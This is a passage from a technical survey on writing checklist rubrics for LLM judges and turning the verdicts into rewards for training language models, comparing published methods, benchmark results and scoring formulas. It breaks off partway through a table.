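| Open to different good answers | Does it use the word "scatter"? | Does it say, in any words, that air sends blue light in all directions more than red? |

An item can be atomic and still be hard to check. Zhang and colleagues call an item "constitutive" if a judge can answer it using only the item and the response, and "presupposing" if the judge has to supply the knowledge. In their example, about why water expands when it freezes, an item that requires a scientifically accurate explanation is presupposing, while one that requires the response to mention hydrogen bonding is close to constitutive. The second kind is safer when the judge is weak but riskier when the item's writer is weak,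 because a wrong fact in an item makes every correct response fail.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) run into this problem in the instructions they give the writer in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They reject "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as an item and recommend adding that the capital is Ottawa, but they also forbid items that answer the user's question directly. The writer can't obey both rules if the user asks what the capital of Canada is.

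Some prompts, such as "Explain machine learning", are too broad for good items because they have so many acceptable answers that a list will either be vague or exclude some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite such prompts as specific scenarios built around one or two key points. When they let a model narrow the prompts without key points, the new prompts referred to guidelines and documents that didn't exist, and the items ended up testing whether the response refused to answer. Their starting model scored 71.0 on the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. It scored 68.6 after training with lists for the original prompts, and 76.5 after training with their full method, which includes the rewritten prompts. ARES also changes the prompts, by writing questions and items together from documents.

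Whether an item is required and whether it separates responses are two tests that often conflict. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tell the writer to leave out anything that isn't essential to a correct response, even if it would improve the response. Shen and colleagues tell the writer to aim for items that the model fails about half the time. The first instruction suits tasks where a response is either acceptable or not, and the second suits ranking responses that are all acceptable. A writer that follows only the second will drop requirements that every response meets and look for differences the user never asked about.

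### How a list goes wrong

Dash and colleagues name four faults and illustrate them with the prompt "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'". A good list has one item for the number of bullet points, one for whether each is about Paris and one for whether the word "travel" appears.

A list that isn't split finely enough might ask in a single item whether the response mentions Paris and uses three bullet points. A response with four bullet points about Paris then gets the same "no" as one with five about Rome. A judge might also say yes when the response meets only one of the two requirements, which a policy can exploit.

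Splitting items too finely distorts how much each requirement counts toward the score. Suppose the writer replaces the item about Paris with three, one for each bullet point. The list now has five items instead of three, so with equal weights the banned word counts for 20% of the score instead of 33%, though nobody decided that it matters less.

"Is the response engaging?" is an invented criterion, because the user didn't ask for an engaging response. The opposite fault is to miss a constraint the user did set. If the user banned the word "travel" and the checklist has no item for it, a response can use the word in every bullet point and still get full marks, however accurately the judge applies the list.

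These faults harm training. Dash and colleagues trained a model on prompts with IFEval-style constraints, keeping the procedure the same but varying the checklists and the judge. The model scored 73.89 on IFEval before training.

| Source of the lists | IFEval with a 20B judge | IFEval with a 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 82.41 | 84.00 |
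| The true constraints from the dataset | 85.90 | 86.58 |

The true constraints scored 10.8 points higher than the model's own lists with the smaller judge and 5.6 points higher with the larger one. Moving to the larger judge added only 1.6 points with DeepSeek-R1's lists, so the lists mattered more than the choice between these two judges. However, most of these prompts split neatly into separate constraints, and the experiment doesn't show which of the four faults mattered most.

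### Hard rules and principles

A checklist can handle the conflict between essential items and useful differences by having two types of item. Liu and Wang define a hard rule as an explicit requirement that a response must meet to be acceptable, and a principle as a quality that a response can have to varying degrees. In the sky prompt, the 150-word limit is a hard rule and the clarity of the explanation is a principle. The judge scores each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle with a whole number from 0 to 100. The number of hard rules met decides the ranking, and the principles only break ties.

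Some hard rules can't be checked by a program. "Recommends a specific college" is a hard rule if the user asked for a recommendation, but the judge has to read the response to decide whether it was met. A program can easily calculate average sentence length, but the result might only be evidence that the response follows a principle.

Hard rules were also more reliable than principles. On instruction-following pairs from RubricBench, the method picked the response the benchmark labels as better 75.8% of the time when hard rules decided the pair, and 43.4% when principles did. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since principles decide only the pairs that tie on hard rules, and the responses in those pairs are likely to be closer in quality.

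Liu and Wang then trained the writer with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 when its list ranked the preferred response above the rejected one and no reward for a tie. Graded principles break ties more easily than hard yes-or-no rules, and the writer shifted towards them. On instruction-following prompts, hard rules fell from 66.1% of its items to 52.5%. Its lists no longer covered some expert items that stated plain requirements, such as writing the whole response in Spanish, and many of the new principles named general qualities such as accuracy. For the prompt "how to drink water", one new item required actionable steps, with posture and swallowing rhythm as examples.

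The F1 score against the experts' lists fell from 46.3 to 38.1, while accuracy at picking the preferred response rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. A preference benchmark alone would therefore have shown a small improvement, even though the writer had become worse at recording what the user asked for.

### Splitting items until they separate responses

Shen and colleagues take the search for differences furthest, with a method they call recursive rubric decomposition. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first list of items. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs, this list averages 7.4 items. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy an item, the model treats it as too coarse and proposes two finer ones.

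The new items then go through filters. One removes any item that favours a response from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that such an item rewards worse responses. Others remove items that largely repeat or contradict an existing one. The process continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. At that point, the average list on JudgeBench has about 20 items.

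The argument for more items comes from a bound on how often the list picks the wrong response. Suppose there are m items with equal weights, each favouring the better response by an average margin μ, with noise of variance σ² and a correlation ρ between the noise on any two items. Then

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp( −mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]) ).

If μ is half of σ and the noise is uncorrelated, the bound is 0.42 with 7 items and 0.08 with 20. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.73 with 7 items and 0.69 with 20, and it never falls below 0.66 however many items are added. Splitting therefore helps very little unless the new items test different things rather than the same thing in different words. The bound also holds only if every item favours the better response on average, which an invented criterion may not do.

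Shen and colleagues tested the lists on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of about 10,000 human preferences. The judge answered each item separately. These are the results with GPT-4o as both writer and judge:

| Method | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| List from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| List written after seeing responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Recursive splitting, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
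| Recursive splitting, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Lists written from the prompt alone did worse than no list, and on JudgeBench they did worse than chance. Ties may partly explain this, since a coarse list often gives both responses the same score and the method then has no winner. With Llama 3.1 405B writing the lists and judging the responses, the full method raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 57.4% to 64.8%.

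Much of the gain on JudgeBench seems to come from Gemini's sample responses. When all the samples came from GPT-4o instead, the full method's score fell from 73.3 to 62.3, losing 11 of the 17.7 points it had gained over using no list. JudgeBench consists of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and a writer that is given a stronger model's answers can draw on them when writing the items. This would also help explain why prompt-only lists did so badly here, while Liu and Wang's writer, which saw no responses, did well on a comparison that didn't depend on solving hard problems.

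The splitting itself has weaker support on JudgeBench. With equal weights, split lists beat unsplit ones by 3.2 points, or about 11 pairs. When the process ran until 20 rejections instead of 15, the score was 66.3, slightly below that of the unsplit lists. The evidence is better on PPE, where splitting gained 6.5 points over a much larger set of pairs. The lists also helped in training. On BiGGen Bench, which covers a range of open-ended tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 77.9 to 79.2 with unsplit lists, 81.3 with split lists and equal weights, and 82.8 with the adjusted weights.

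Some of the finished lists still contain items that don't suit the request. One user wanted a sales email to online shops for a website speed service, as short as possible and focused on revenue. The first list had seven sensible items, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The final list had 30, including items that called for an analogy, a case study, statistics, a well-known company and a description of techniques such as caching, and two that rewarded mentioning better search rankings. Only one item was about brevity, and it no longer had a word limit. For a question about how many apples are left, which needs a one-line answer, the process added two items that reward storytelling.

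The researchers recognise the risk of over-splitting and rely on the redundancy filter and the stopping rule to control it. Neither the filter, the rule nor the comparison with a weak model checks whether the user wanted what an item requires. Shen and colleagues also warn that the comparison can fail where people prefer brevity or caution.

### Trying the list on a known good answer

Testing the email checklist on an answer already known to be good would have exposed the problem. The RLCF researchers define a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if it gets "yes" on every item, and Dash and colleagues give their writer nearly the same instruction. A good answer should therefore pass every essential item. A three-sentence email could say that faster shops sell more, offer to speed up the site and invite a reply. It would pass all seven of the original items but only a handful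 of the final 30, so a policy trained on the final list would learn to write a long email.

When a good answer fails an essential item, the item may be invented or too narrow, or the judge may have misread it. Occasionally the answer is worse than everyone thought. Items that only describe a better response can stay on the list as principles or with a low weight, and a good answer doesn't have to pass them.

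The check is most useful with several good answers that differ from one another, because an answer will nearly always pass items extracted from it, including the one about pebbles. If a good explanation of the sky fails the pebble item because it uses a different comparison, the item is too narrow.

A list that misses a constraint can still pass this check, because a good answer meets whatever requirements the list does include. To find the gaps, someone can edit the good answer to violate one requirement at a time and rerun the list after each edit. For example, if the task bans the word "travel" and adding it to a good answer about Paris doesn't turn any verdict to "no", either the list has no item for the ban or the judge isn't applying it.

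## Judging each item, and whether this beats one overall judgement

Even a good checklist gives bad scores if the judge applies it badly. The score also depends on which answers the judge may give, how many items it sees at once, whether it must point to evidence, how many times it repeats each judgement, and which items a program checks instead. The evidence on whether checklists beat one overall judgement is more mixed than their popularity suggests.

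### Yes, no or a grade

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to read and to dispute, but even a borderline response must get a yes or a no. An explanation of the sky with one hard word gets the same "no" on "uses words a ten-year-old knows" as an explanation full of them. RLCF's judge instead scores each item from 0 to 100. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels, with 0 for a quality that is absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that allows yes-or-no items, items with ordered levels and items with unordered categories in the same list.

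Finer grades require the judge to make finer distinctions. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On the one yes-or-no item, about factual accuracy, the judge was right 87% of the time. On the four items with ordered levels, it chose exactly the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Because the test had only one yes-or-no item, the judge's better performance on it could be due to either the format or the subject.

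In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared yes-or-no verdicts with grades from 0 to 10 on identical items, using each as a reward to train small models on medical and scientific questions. They took the majority vote of three stronger models as the right verdict, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with those models, not with people. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its grades were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings. But the grades produced fewer ties within rollout groups, and the policies trained on them scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, the policies trained on grades scored higher in only three of eight.

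Many of these gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The pattern still makes sense for GRPO, where a slightly less accurate judge that gives the responses different scores can be more useful than a more accurate one that gives them the same score.

Autorubric lets the judge answer "cannot assess" for an item it can't decide, and offers four ways to score that verdict: leave the item out, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. The choice can change the score considerably. Suppose a response to the sky prompt fails T2 (weight 3), the judge can't assess U2 (weight 2), and the response passes the other items, which have a total weight of 5. Leaving U2 out gives 5/8, or about 0.63. Half credit gives 0.6, and no credit gives 0.5.

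### One item at a time or the whole list

The judge can grade each item in a separate call, seeing only the prompt, the response and that item. It can also read the whole list and return all the verdicts at once, which takes far fewer calls. The usual worry about the single call is the halo effect, known from studies of human markers, where a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others.

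Language models also show the halo effect, but not unusually strongly. Sunkavalli had model judges mark separate traits of school essays from two sets that trained people had also marked. He used a statistical model to remove the variation it could explain, then measured how strongly the remaining variation was correlated across traits. On one set, the median correlation was 0.19 for the judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater on either set.

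A weak judge has more trouble grading a whole list at once than one item at a time. When Zhang, Li and colleagues put all the items into one call, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B output "yes" more often at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Policies trained with one call per item did better than those trained with one call for the whole list in 10 of 16 comparisons.

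Asking checklist questions separately does not always make a difference. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim et al., 2024) compared single questions with groups of questions in a pilot and found no noticeable change, so it put related questions into one call to save money. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three current low-priced judges both ways on nine sets of human-labelled responses, and its main conclusions held in both modes. It also notes that sending items separately multiplies the number of requests by the number of items but raises the cost far less. Separate calls therefore seem a sensible default for a small judge and optional for a strong one.

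### Evidence and explanations

Requiring a judge to quote the response makes it harder to give credit for something that isn't there. Hong and colleagues split each text into numbered units, such as sentences, and require the judge to cite the units that support its verdicts. A program then checks the citations against rules that depend on the type of item.

They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Without the evidence step, agreement fell on all four datasets, from 0.708 to 0.683 on school essays and by between 0.02 and 0.05 on the other three. Each drop is small compared with its margin of error.

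A program can confirm that a sentence the judge quotes to support a "yes" is in the response, but not that the sentence satisfies the item. The judge also has nothing to quote when the response leaves something out.

Many judges also write a short explanation, usually before the verdict so that the reasoning comes first. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the opposite order worked better. Policies trained with verdict-first judges had the best average score in 12 of 16 settings, and the verdicts were the most accurate in five of eight. The benefit was clearest with Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong explanation and then give a verdict that matches it. Verdict-first judges also marked items as met more often, so they correctly identified more of the items that a response met and fewer of those it missed.

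### RLCF's scoring procedure

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* combines graded verdicts, repeated sampling and programs. For each item, a 72-billion-parameter judge writes a score from 0 to 100. The judge does this 25 times with a lot of randomness, and the researchers average the results. A model also writes a program for the item, but only if it is highly confident that code can check the requirement exactly. The program returns 0 or 100. The score for the item is then

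s = (J + V) / 2,

where J is the average of the 25 scores and V is the program's result. If the item has no program, s is just J.

Programs are there because language models are bad at counting. A judge may not notice that a text has only two instances of the letter R when the prompt asked for three, but a one-line program will. Averaging the program's result with the judge's score loses part of this advantage. If an explanation of the sky runs to 180 words and the judge gives it 90 for "under 150 words", the program gives 0 and the item still scores 45. Averaging limits the damage from badly written programs, but where someone has tested the program, it should decide the item alone.

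An example of the procedure uses a request to translate a short greeting into Spanish. The two responses are a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. The checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation.

| Scorer | Correct translation | Jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge without a list, 25 samples | 100 | 100 |
| Program | 100 | 100 |
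| Judge with the list | 95.2 | 0 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 25.5 | 0 |

If the program covers only the question about Spanish, the jumble gets 50 for that item and 0 for the other. The items have equal weights, so its total is 25, compared with about 96 for the correct translation. The program's mistake affects the scores, but the correct translation still ranks higher.

This is one example the researchers picked, so it doesn't show that a judge without a list can't detect gibberish. On another prompt, about firefighters with dyspraxia, the judge without a list gave a similar jumble 0, and the judge with the list gave it 13.6. The reward model caught the gibberish in both cases.

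Grading the training responses with 25 samples per item took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. It took 72 hours with 10 samples, 40 hours with 5 and 32 hours with 3. Models trained on scores from fewer samples did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench their gains were less consistent, especially for constraints on an answer's content or situation. Five samples seem enough for most purposes, with more for items where the judge has to interpret an ambiguous requirement.

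### What repetition can't fix

Averaging removes random variation between one judge's answers, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. In the chatbot test of Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch combined three or five runs of the same judge. This raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-5.4-nano by 2.0 to 4.1. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.1 to 5.4 points, but its agreement with the right answers stayed close to chance. They tested each configuration only once, so some of these differences are luck.

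A panel of different models should do better if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. A majority vote of the same three judges was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with two decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They expected such different designs to make different mistakes. On the verdicts that one decision model, Jev, got wrong with the most confidence, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with about 48%. Passing doubtful items from Jev to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the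 cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

Decision models may be more useful for saving money than for improving accuracy. Jev judged about 5,000 response–item pairs for six cents, and the language-model judges cost at least 16 times as much as either decision model. In 27 comparisons with language-model judges that judged one item at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. Its probabilities also provide a graded score from one call instead of 25 samples.

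### Do checklists bring judges closer to people?

The early case for checklists rested on two methods from 2024. In CheckEval, people write the first questions, and GPT-4o adds related ones and filters out poor ones. A judge model then answers about 25 yes-or-no questions for each broad dimension, such as relevance, and the score is the share answered "yes". Lee and colleagues compared this with G-Eval, in which the judge gives each dimension a single score, usually from 1 to 5. They had twelve models judge news summaries and conversational replies, and measured how far the models agreed with one another.

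| Agreement among the 12 judges | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, Fleiss' kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Conversations, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Conversations, Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Alpha has the same scale as kappa, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which one is used. On conversations, the gain is 0.39 by one measure and 0.11 by the other. The strength of the judge also matters. With CheckEval, the largest open models reached 0.67 on both datasets, while the smallest reached only 0.24 and 0.17.

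Agreement among judges is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the study of decision models, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded items. On one of them, HelpSteer2, the three language-model judges were right between 39% and 55% of the time, while a baseline that always predicted the same level was right 60% of the time.

On summaries, all 12 judges correlated better with human marks when using CheckEval than when using G-Eval, by between 0.01 and 0.27. On conversations, 10 of the 12 did. The strong judges gained least. On summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.52, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.24 to 0.41.

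Part of the gain may come from a finer scale. The share of 25 questions answered yes can take 26 values, while a mark from 1 to 5 can take only five, so G-Eval gives the same mark to many texts that people would rank differently. Weighting the possible marks by their probabilities and averaging them, as Girrbach and colleagues did, would remove most of those ties without a checklist. G-Eval also marks each dimension separately, so the comparison is between a coarse list and a fine one.

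TICK's lists are shorter, normally two to eight questions. Cook and colleagues, who introduced it, reported that such lists improved the judge's agreement with people. They also had a model revise its own responses using the verdicts.

Later tests by other researchers have been less favourable. Hong and colleagues compared CheckEval, as a baseline, with a judge that read the original criteria and gave one overall score. Across four models and four datasets, CheckEval agreed better with the human scores in 9 of the 16 cases. On essays by learners of English, it did worse than the overall judge with all four models.

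Much of the difference came from the scale of the scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement on the learner essays was 0.24 for the overall score and 0.11 for CheckEval. The researchers then used 200 essays with human marks to learn how to convert each method's scores to the human scale, which raised agreement to 0.34 and 0.33 respectively. On the other three datasets, CheckEval was ahead after the same conversion by no more than about 0.02. Scores on the wrong scale are a problem for anyone reporting marks, but much less of a problem for DPO or GRPO.

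Hong and colleagues' own method, RULERS, did better than both. It turns the criteria into a fixed checklist, requires evidence and converts the result to the human scale. With the same judge, it reached 0.71 on school essays and 0.53 on the learner essays, against 0.54 and 0.34 for the converted overall score. But RULERS learned its conversion from several trait scores, so it could also learn how much each trait mattered to the human markers, while the conversion of the overall score had only one number to use. Separate verdicts may therefore have helped because they could be fitted to human marks, which RLCF, for example, does not use.

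Weng and colleagues' items and Shen and colleagues' prompt-only checklists also did worse than an overall judgement. RLCF's scores predicted preferences less accurately than dedicated reward models did.

### Using a list only when the judge is unsure

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examines whether every response needs a checklist. GPT-4o wrote six kinds of checklist: a baseline, one with half as many items, one with 1.5 times as many, one that anticipated possible answers, one that GPT-4o criticised and rewrote, and one that used TICK's prompt without its examples. Eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models up to GPT-4o, then chose the better response in 885 pairs and scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5. Each judge repeated every judgement ten times.

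On the pairs, using no checklist was the worst of the seven options for six of the eight judges, compared with about one expected by chance. But no way of writing the checklist was consistently best. TICK's prompt was the best for three judges, and the version that anticipates answers was the best for two, including GPT-4o. For the smaller judges, checklists improved accuracy only slightly.

When judges scored single responses, having no checklist was never the worst option. The baseline list was the worst for four of the eight judges. It seems a poor list can do more harm when the judge has to score a response than when it only has to pick a winner.

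The researchers also tried using the list selectively. The judge first made its ten judgements without a list, and was given one only if those judgements disagreed enough. This made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and list on the pairs, and in none of the 48 on single responses. For several judges, including GPT-4o, selective use on the pairs often beat both using no list and using one every time. This is plausible because a judge that picks the same winner all ten times has little to gain from a list and might be misled by a bad item.

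In these tests the judge answered the items and then gave its own overall result, without a formula to add up the verdicts. The study is therefore good evidence about using checklists to prepare for an overall judgement, but weaker evidence about the weighted average that most training methods use.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time, with a 7-billion-parameter judge, to see which ones lowered its agreement with human scores. In the checklists that lowered agreement overall, about 40% of the items also lowered it individually, though usually by a small amount. When the researchers read a sample of these items, they judged more than 85% of them to be usable, and most of those matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. An item can check for exactly what the user wanted and still lower agreement if the human scorers weren't paying attention to that requirement.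 The human scores for single responses were also inconsistent, with the three experts' scores correlating at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones.

### What to split

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, controlled the comparison more tightly. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The judge model, the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions stayed the same, and only the method of judging changed:

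- **Split the answer.** The judge lists the claims in the candidate and checks each against the reference.
- **Holistic.** The judge considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, without listing claims.
- **Split the reference.** The judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Split both.** The judge makes both lists.

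Zhang built the test cases from three question-answering datasets, with 200 questions and two candidates per question in each. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. On ASQA, where an ambiguous question has several correct answers depending on how one reads it, the other candidate gave only half of the answers. These are the percentages of ASQA cases that each judge labelled correctly:

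| Judge | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | not tested | not tested |

Splitting the answer did 7.25 to 15.5 points worse than the holistic judge and used more tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for). Splitting the reference did 12.5 to 21.25 points better than the holistic judge and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Splitting both gave results between these two and used the most tokens.

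A list of claims made from the candidate answer can't show what that answer omits. In one case, the question was about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. The candidate gave the date of its ratification, while the reference answer also covered its passage. A judge that splits the candidate into claims finds one and confirms it, whereas a judge that splits the reference finds two, one of which is missing from the candidate. When the judges split the candidate, GPT-4.1 identified only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete, and Gemini Flash Lite 12.5%. When they split the reference, the figures rose to 87% and 74.5%.

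The instructions were not quite equal, because the holistic ones mentioned completeness and the main instructions for splitting the answer didn't. Zhang checked this on 50 ASQA cases with a version of the splitting instructions that asked for completeness. Opus still got only 78% right, against 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic instructions. The gap also remained when the length of the judge's output was limited.

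QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The holistic judge scored 1.75 to 7 points higher than splitting the answer. Because the holistic judge was right at least 99% of the time, splitting the reference could add almost nothing, and it used 63% to 69% more tokens.

The result was reversed on TruthfulQA, where splitting the answer into claims was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than judging it holistically. The difference was significant for two of the four judges. TruthfulQA's bad candidates are common misconceptions, which contradict the reference instead of leaving something out, and checking claims one by one is a reasonable way to find a false claim.

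The result also depends on how strict the label is. Zhang labelled 60 of the cases by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all incomplete ASQA answers that he thought were good enough to count as supported. By his labels, the judge that split the answer was right on 54 or 55 cases, the holistic judge on 52 or 53, and the judge that split the reference on 50 to 52. The differences are tiny, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. But they show that a judge can be very good at finding omissions and still be wrong about whether the omissions matter.

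The problem with the item about pebbles in a pond is more visible in a test with 100 answers written by models. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as supported. Some of the rejected answers were incomplete, but a good answer doesn't have to contain everything in the reference.

Zhang's holistic judge still had named criteria, so it was in effect reading four universal items and giving one verdict. That makes it harder to beat than a judge told to "rate this from 1 to 10". All four methods also left the final label to the judge, so the comparison doesn't test a formula that adds up separate verdicts, but it does show where the items should come from. In the sky checklist, only T2 would catch a response whose claims are all true but which never mentions scattering.

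### Keeping precision and recall apart

A judge can account for both false claims and omissions by scoring them separately. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) does this for legal questions with a method called DeCE. The judge splits the model's answer into elements and checks each against an expert's answer. Precision, P, is the share of elements that the expert's answer supports. The judge also turns the expert's required information into a list of criteria. Recall, R, is the share of these criteria that the model's answer meets. If the expert's answer supports four of six elements and the model's answer meets three of four criteria, P is 0.67 and R is 0.75.

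To get a single number for comparison, the researchers use F2, which gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

In the example, F2 is 0.73. One reason for favouring recall is that a lawyer can often cite a valid case that the expert's answer doesn't mention. The judge then marks the citation as unsupported, which makes precision too low.

Lawyers assessed 100 answers, from five models on 20 questions. DeCE's F2 score correlated with theirs at 0.78. When the same judge model saw the expert's answer and gave a single mark from 0 to 4, the correlation was only 0.35. But the lawyers' score was also an F2 score, calculated from their own assessments of precision and recall, which gives DeCE a large advantage over a method that gives one general mark. A fairer comparison is with G-Eval and GPTScore, which were also set up to score precision and recall and reached 0.42 and 0.48. Writing criteria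 for each question seems to have helped beyond naming the two dimensions.

The separate scores also show differences that a single mark hides. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average mark of the five models and a median recall close to 1, but its median precision was only about 0.42. A smaller model trained on legal texts had the lowest share of top marks but the highest median precision, at about 0.50. Someone choosing a model to draft a first answer might want Gemini 2.5 Pro, while someone who has to check every claim before it goes to a client might prefer the smaller model.

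## Turning verdicts into a reward

GRPO needs a single number for each response, but a checklist may produce six verdicts or sixty. The rule for combining them determines which failures a response can offset by meeting other criteria, and therefore which failures training will allow.

Four example answers to the sky prompt receive different verdicts. Response A runs over 150 words and fails only T1. Response B claims that the sky reflects the sea and never mentions scattering, so it fails U2 and T2. Response C skips a step in its explanation and fails only U3. Response D passes everything.

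### What each rule assumes

The simplest rule is the plain share of items passed,

R = Σ sₖ / K,

where K is the number of items. It assumes that all items matter equally, which is rarely true. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor items can then outweigh an essential one. B gets 4/6 under this rule. An answer that explained scattering correctly but was too long, skipped a step and used a hard word would get only 3/6.

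The weighted mean, R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, puts these two in the right order, with 0.5 for B and 0.7 for the clumsy but correct answer. It is the default in this field, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). It assumes that enough success on other items can make up for any failure. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a useful test of whether the weights are right, which is to find the highest score a response can keep after failing exactly one core item. If U2 and T2 are the core items of the sky list, that score is 0.8, for a response that contains a falsehood and is otherwise perfect. Whoever gave truth a weight of 2 may not have intended such a response to score that high.

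Weights are harder to control on long checklists, because a category gains influence just by having more items. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets built by AI agents on 129 items, fixes the total weight of each category in advance. When an item doesn't apply, the others in its category take on its weight. Individual items range from 0.08% of the score, for the file extension, to 10.36%, for the accuracy of the final calculation.

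The all-or-nothing rule multiplies yes-or-no verdicts,

R = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ,

so that one "no" gives 0. This matches the RLCF researchers' definition of an acceptable response, but it assumes that every item is essential and that the judge is nearly always right. If each verdict is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a perfect response gets its 1 only 74% of the time with six items and 36% of the time with twenty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a compromise in which small groups of items must all hold to earn credit, and the reward is the weighted mean over the groups.

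A required item leaves the weighted mean alone unless the response fails that item:

R = g × Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where g is 0 if the response fails the required item and 1 otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets 0 if it scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or if it earns only partial credit (0.5 or more, but less than 1) on two of them. Repetition loops and mixed languages also set the reward to 0. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, limits the damage: breaking a strict item gives a penalty score to one dimension of the list and leaves the other dimensions as they were.

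Items for faults can carry negative weights. The usual formula divides by the positive weights only and clips the result:

R = clip( Σ wₖsₖ / Σ₊ wₖ ),

where Σ₊ adds up the positive weights and clip turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. Suppose "It makes a false claim", with weight −2, replaces U2. The four responses then score 0.875, 0.375, 0.875 and 1. These numbers are a shifted and stretched version of the weighted means, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. Only the clipping can make a difference. With many fault items, several poor responses may fall below 0 and tie there, even if one of them is much worse than the others.

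All these formulas except the product treat the items as unrelated, apart from any required one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that items often depend on one another. For example, B passes U3 because each of its steps follows from the last, so it earns credit for its reasoning even though its conclusion is false. The paper's method, GEAR, builds a graph of the dependencies and adjusts each item's score based on the items it depends on, then adds up the adjusted scores.

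The judge can also read the whole list and return one score. Gunjal and colleagues tried this as one of two ways to combine items. It avoids setting weights by hand and lets the judge account for dependencies between items. But it assumes that the judge weighs the items sensibly, and nobody can recompute the score to check.

### The four responses under four rules

Under the weighted mean, the rewards are 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.825 and their standard deviation about 0.192, so A's advantage is (0.9 − 0.825) / 0.192, or about 0.39. The table gives each reward, with the advantage in brackets.

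| Response | Plain share | Weighted mean | All-or-nothing | Weighted mean, U2 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails T1) | 0.83 (0) | 0.9 (+0.39) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.9 (+0.49) |
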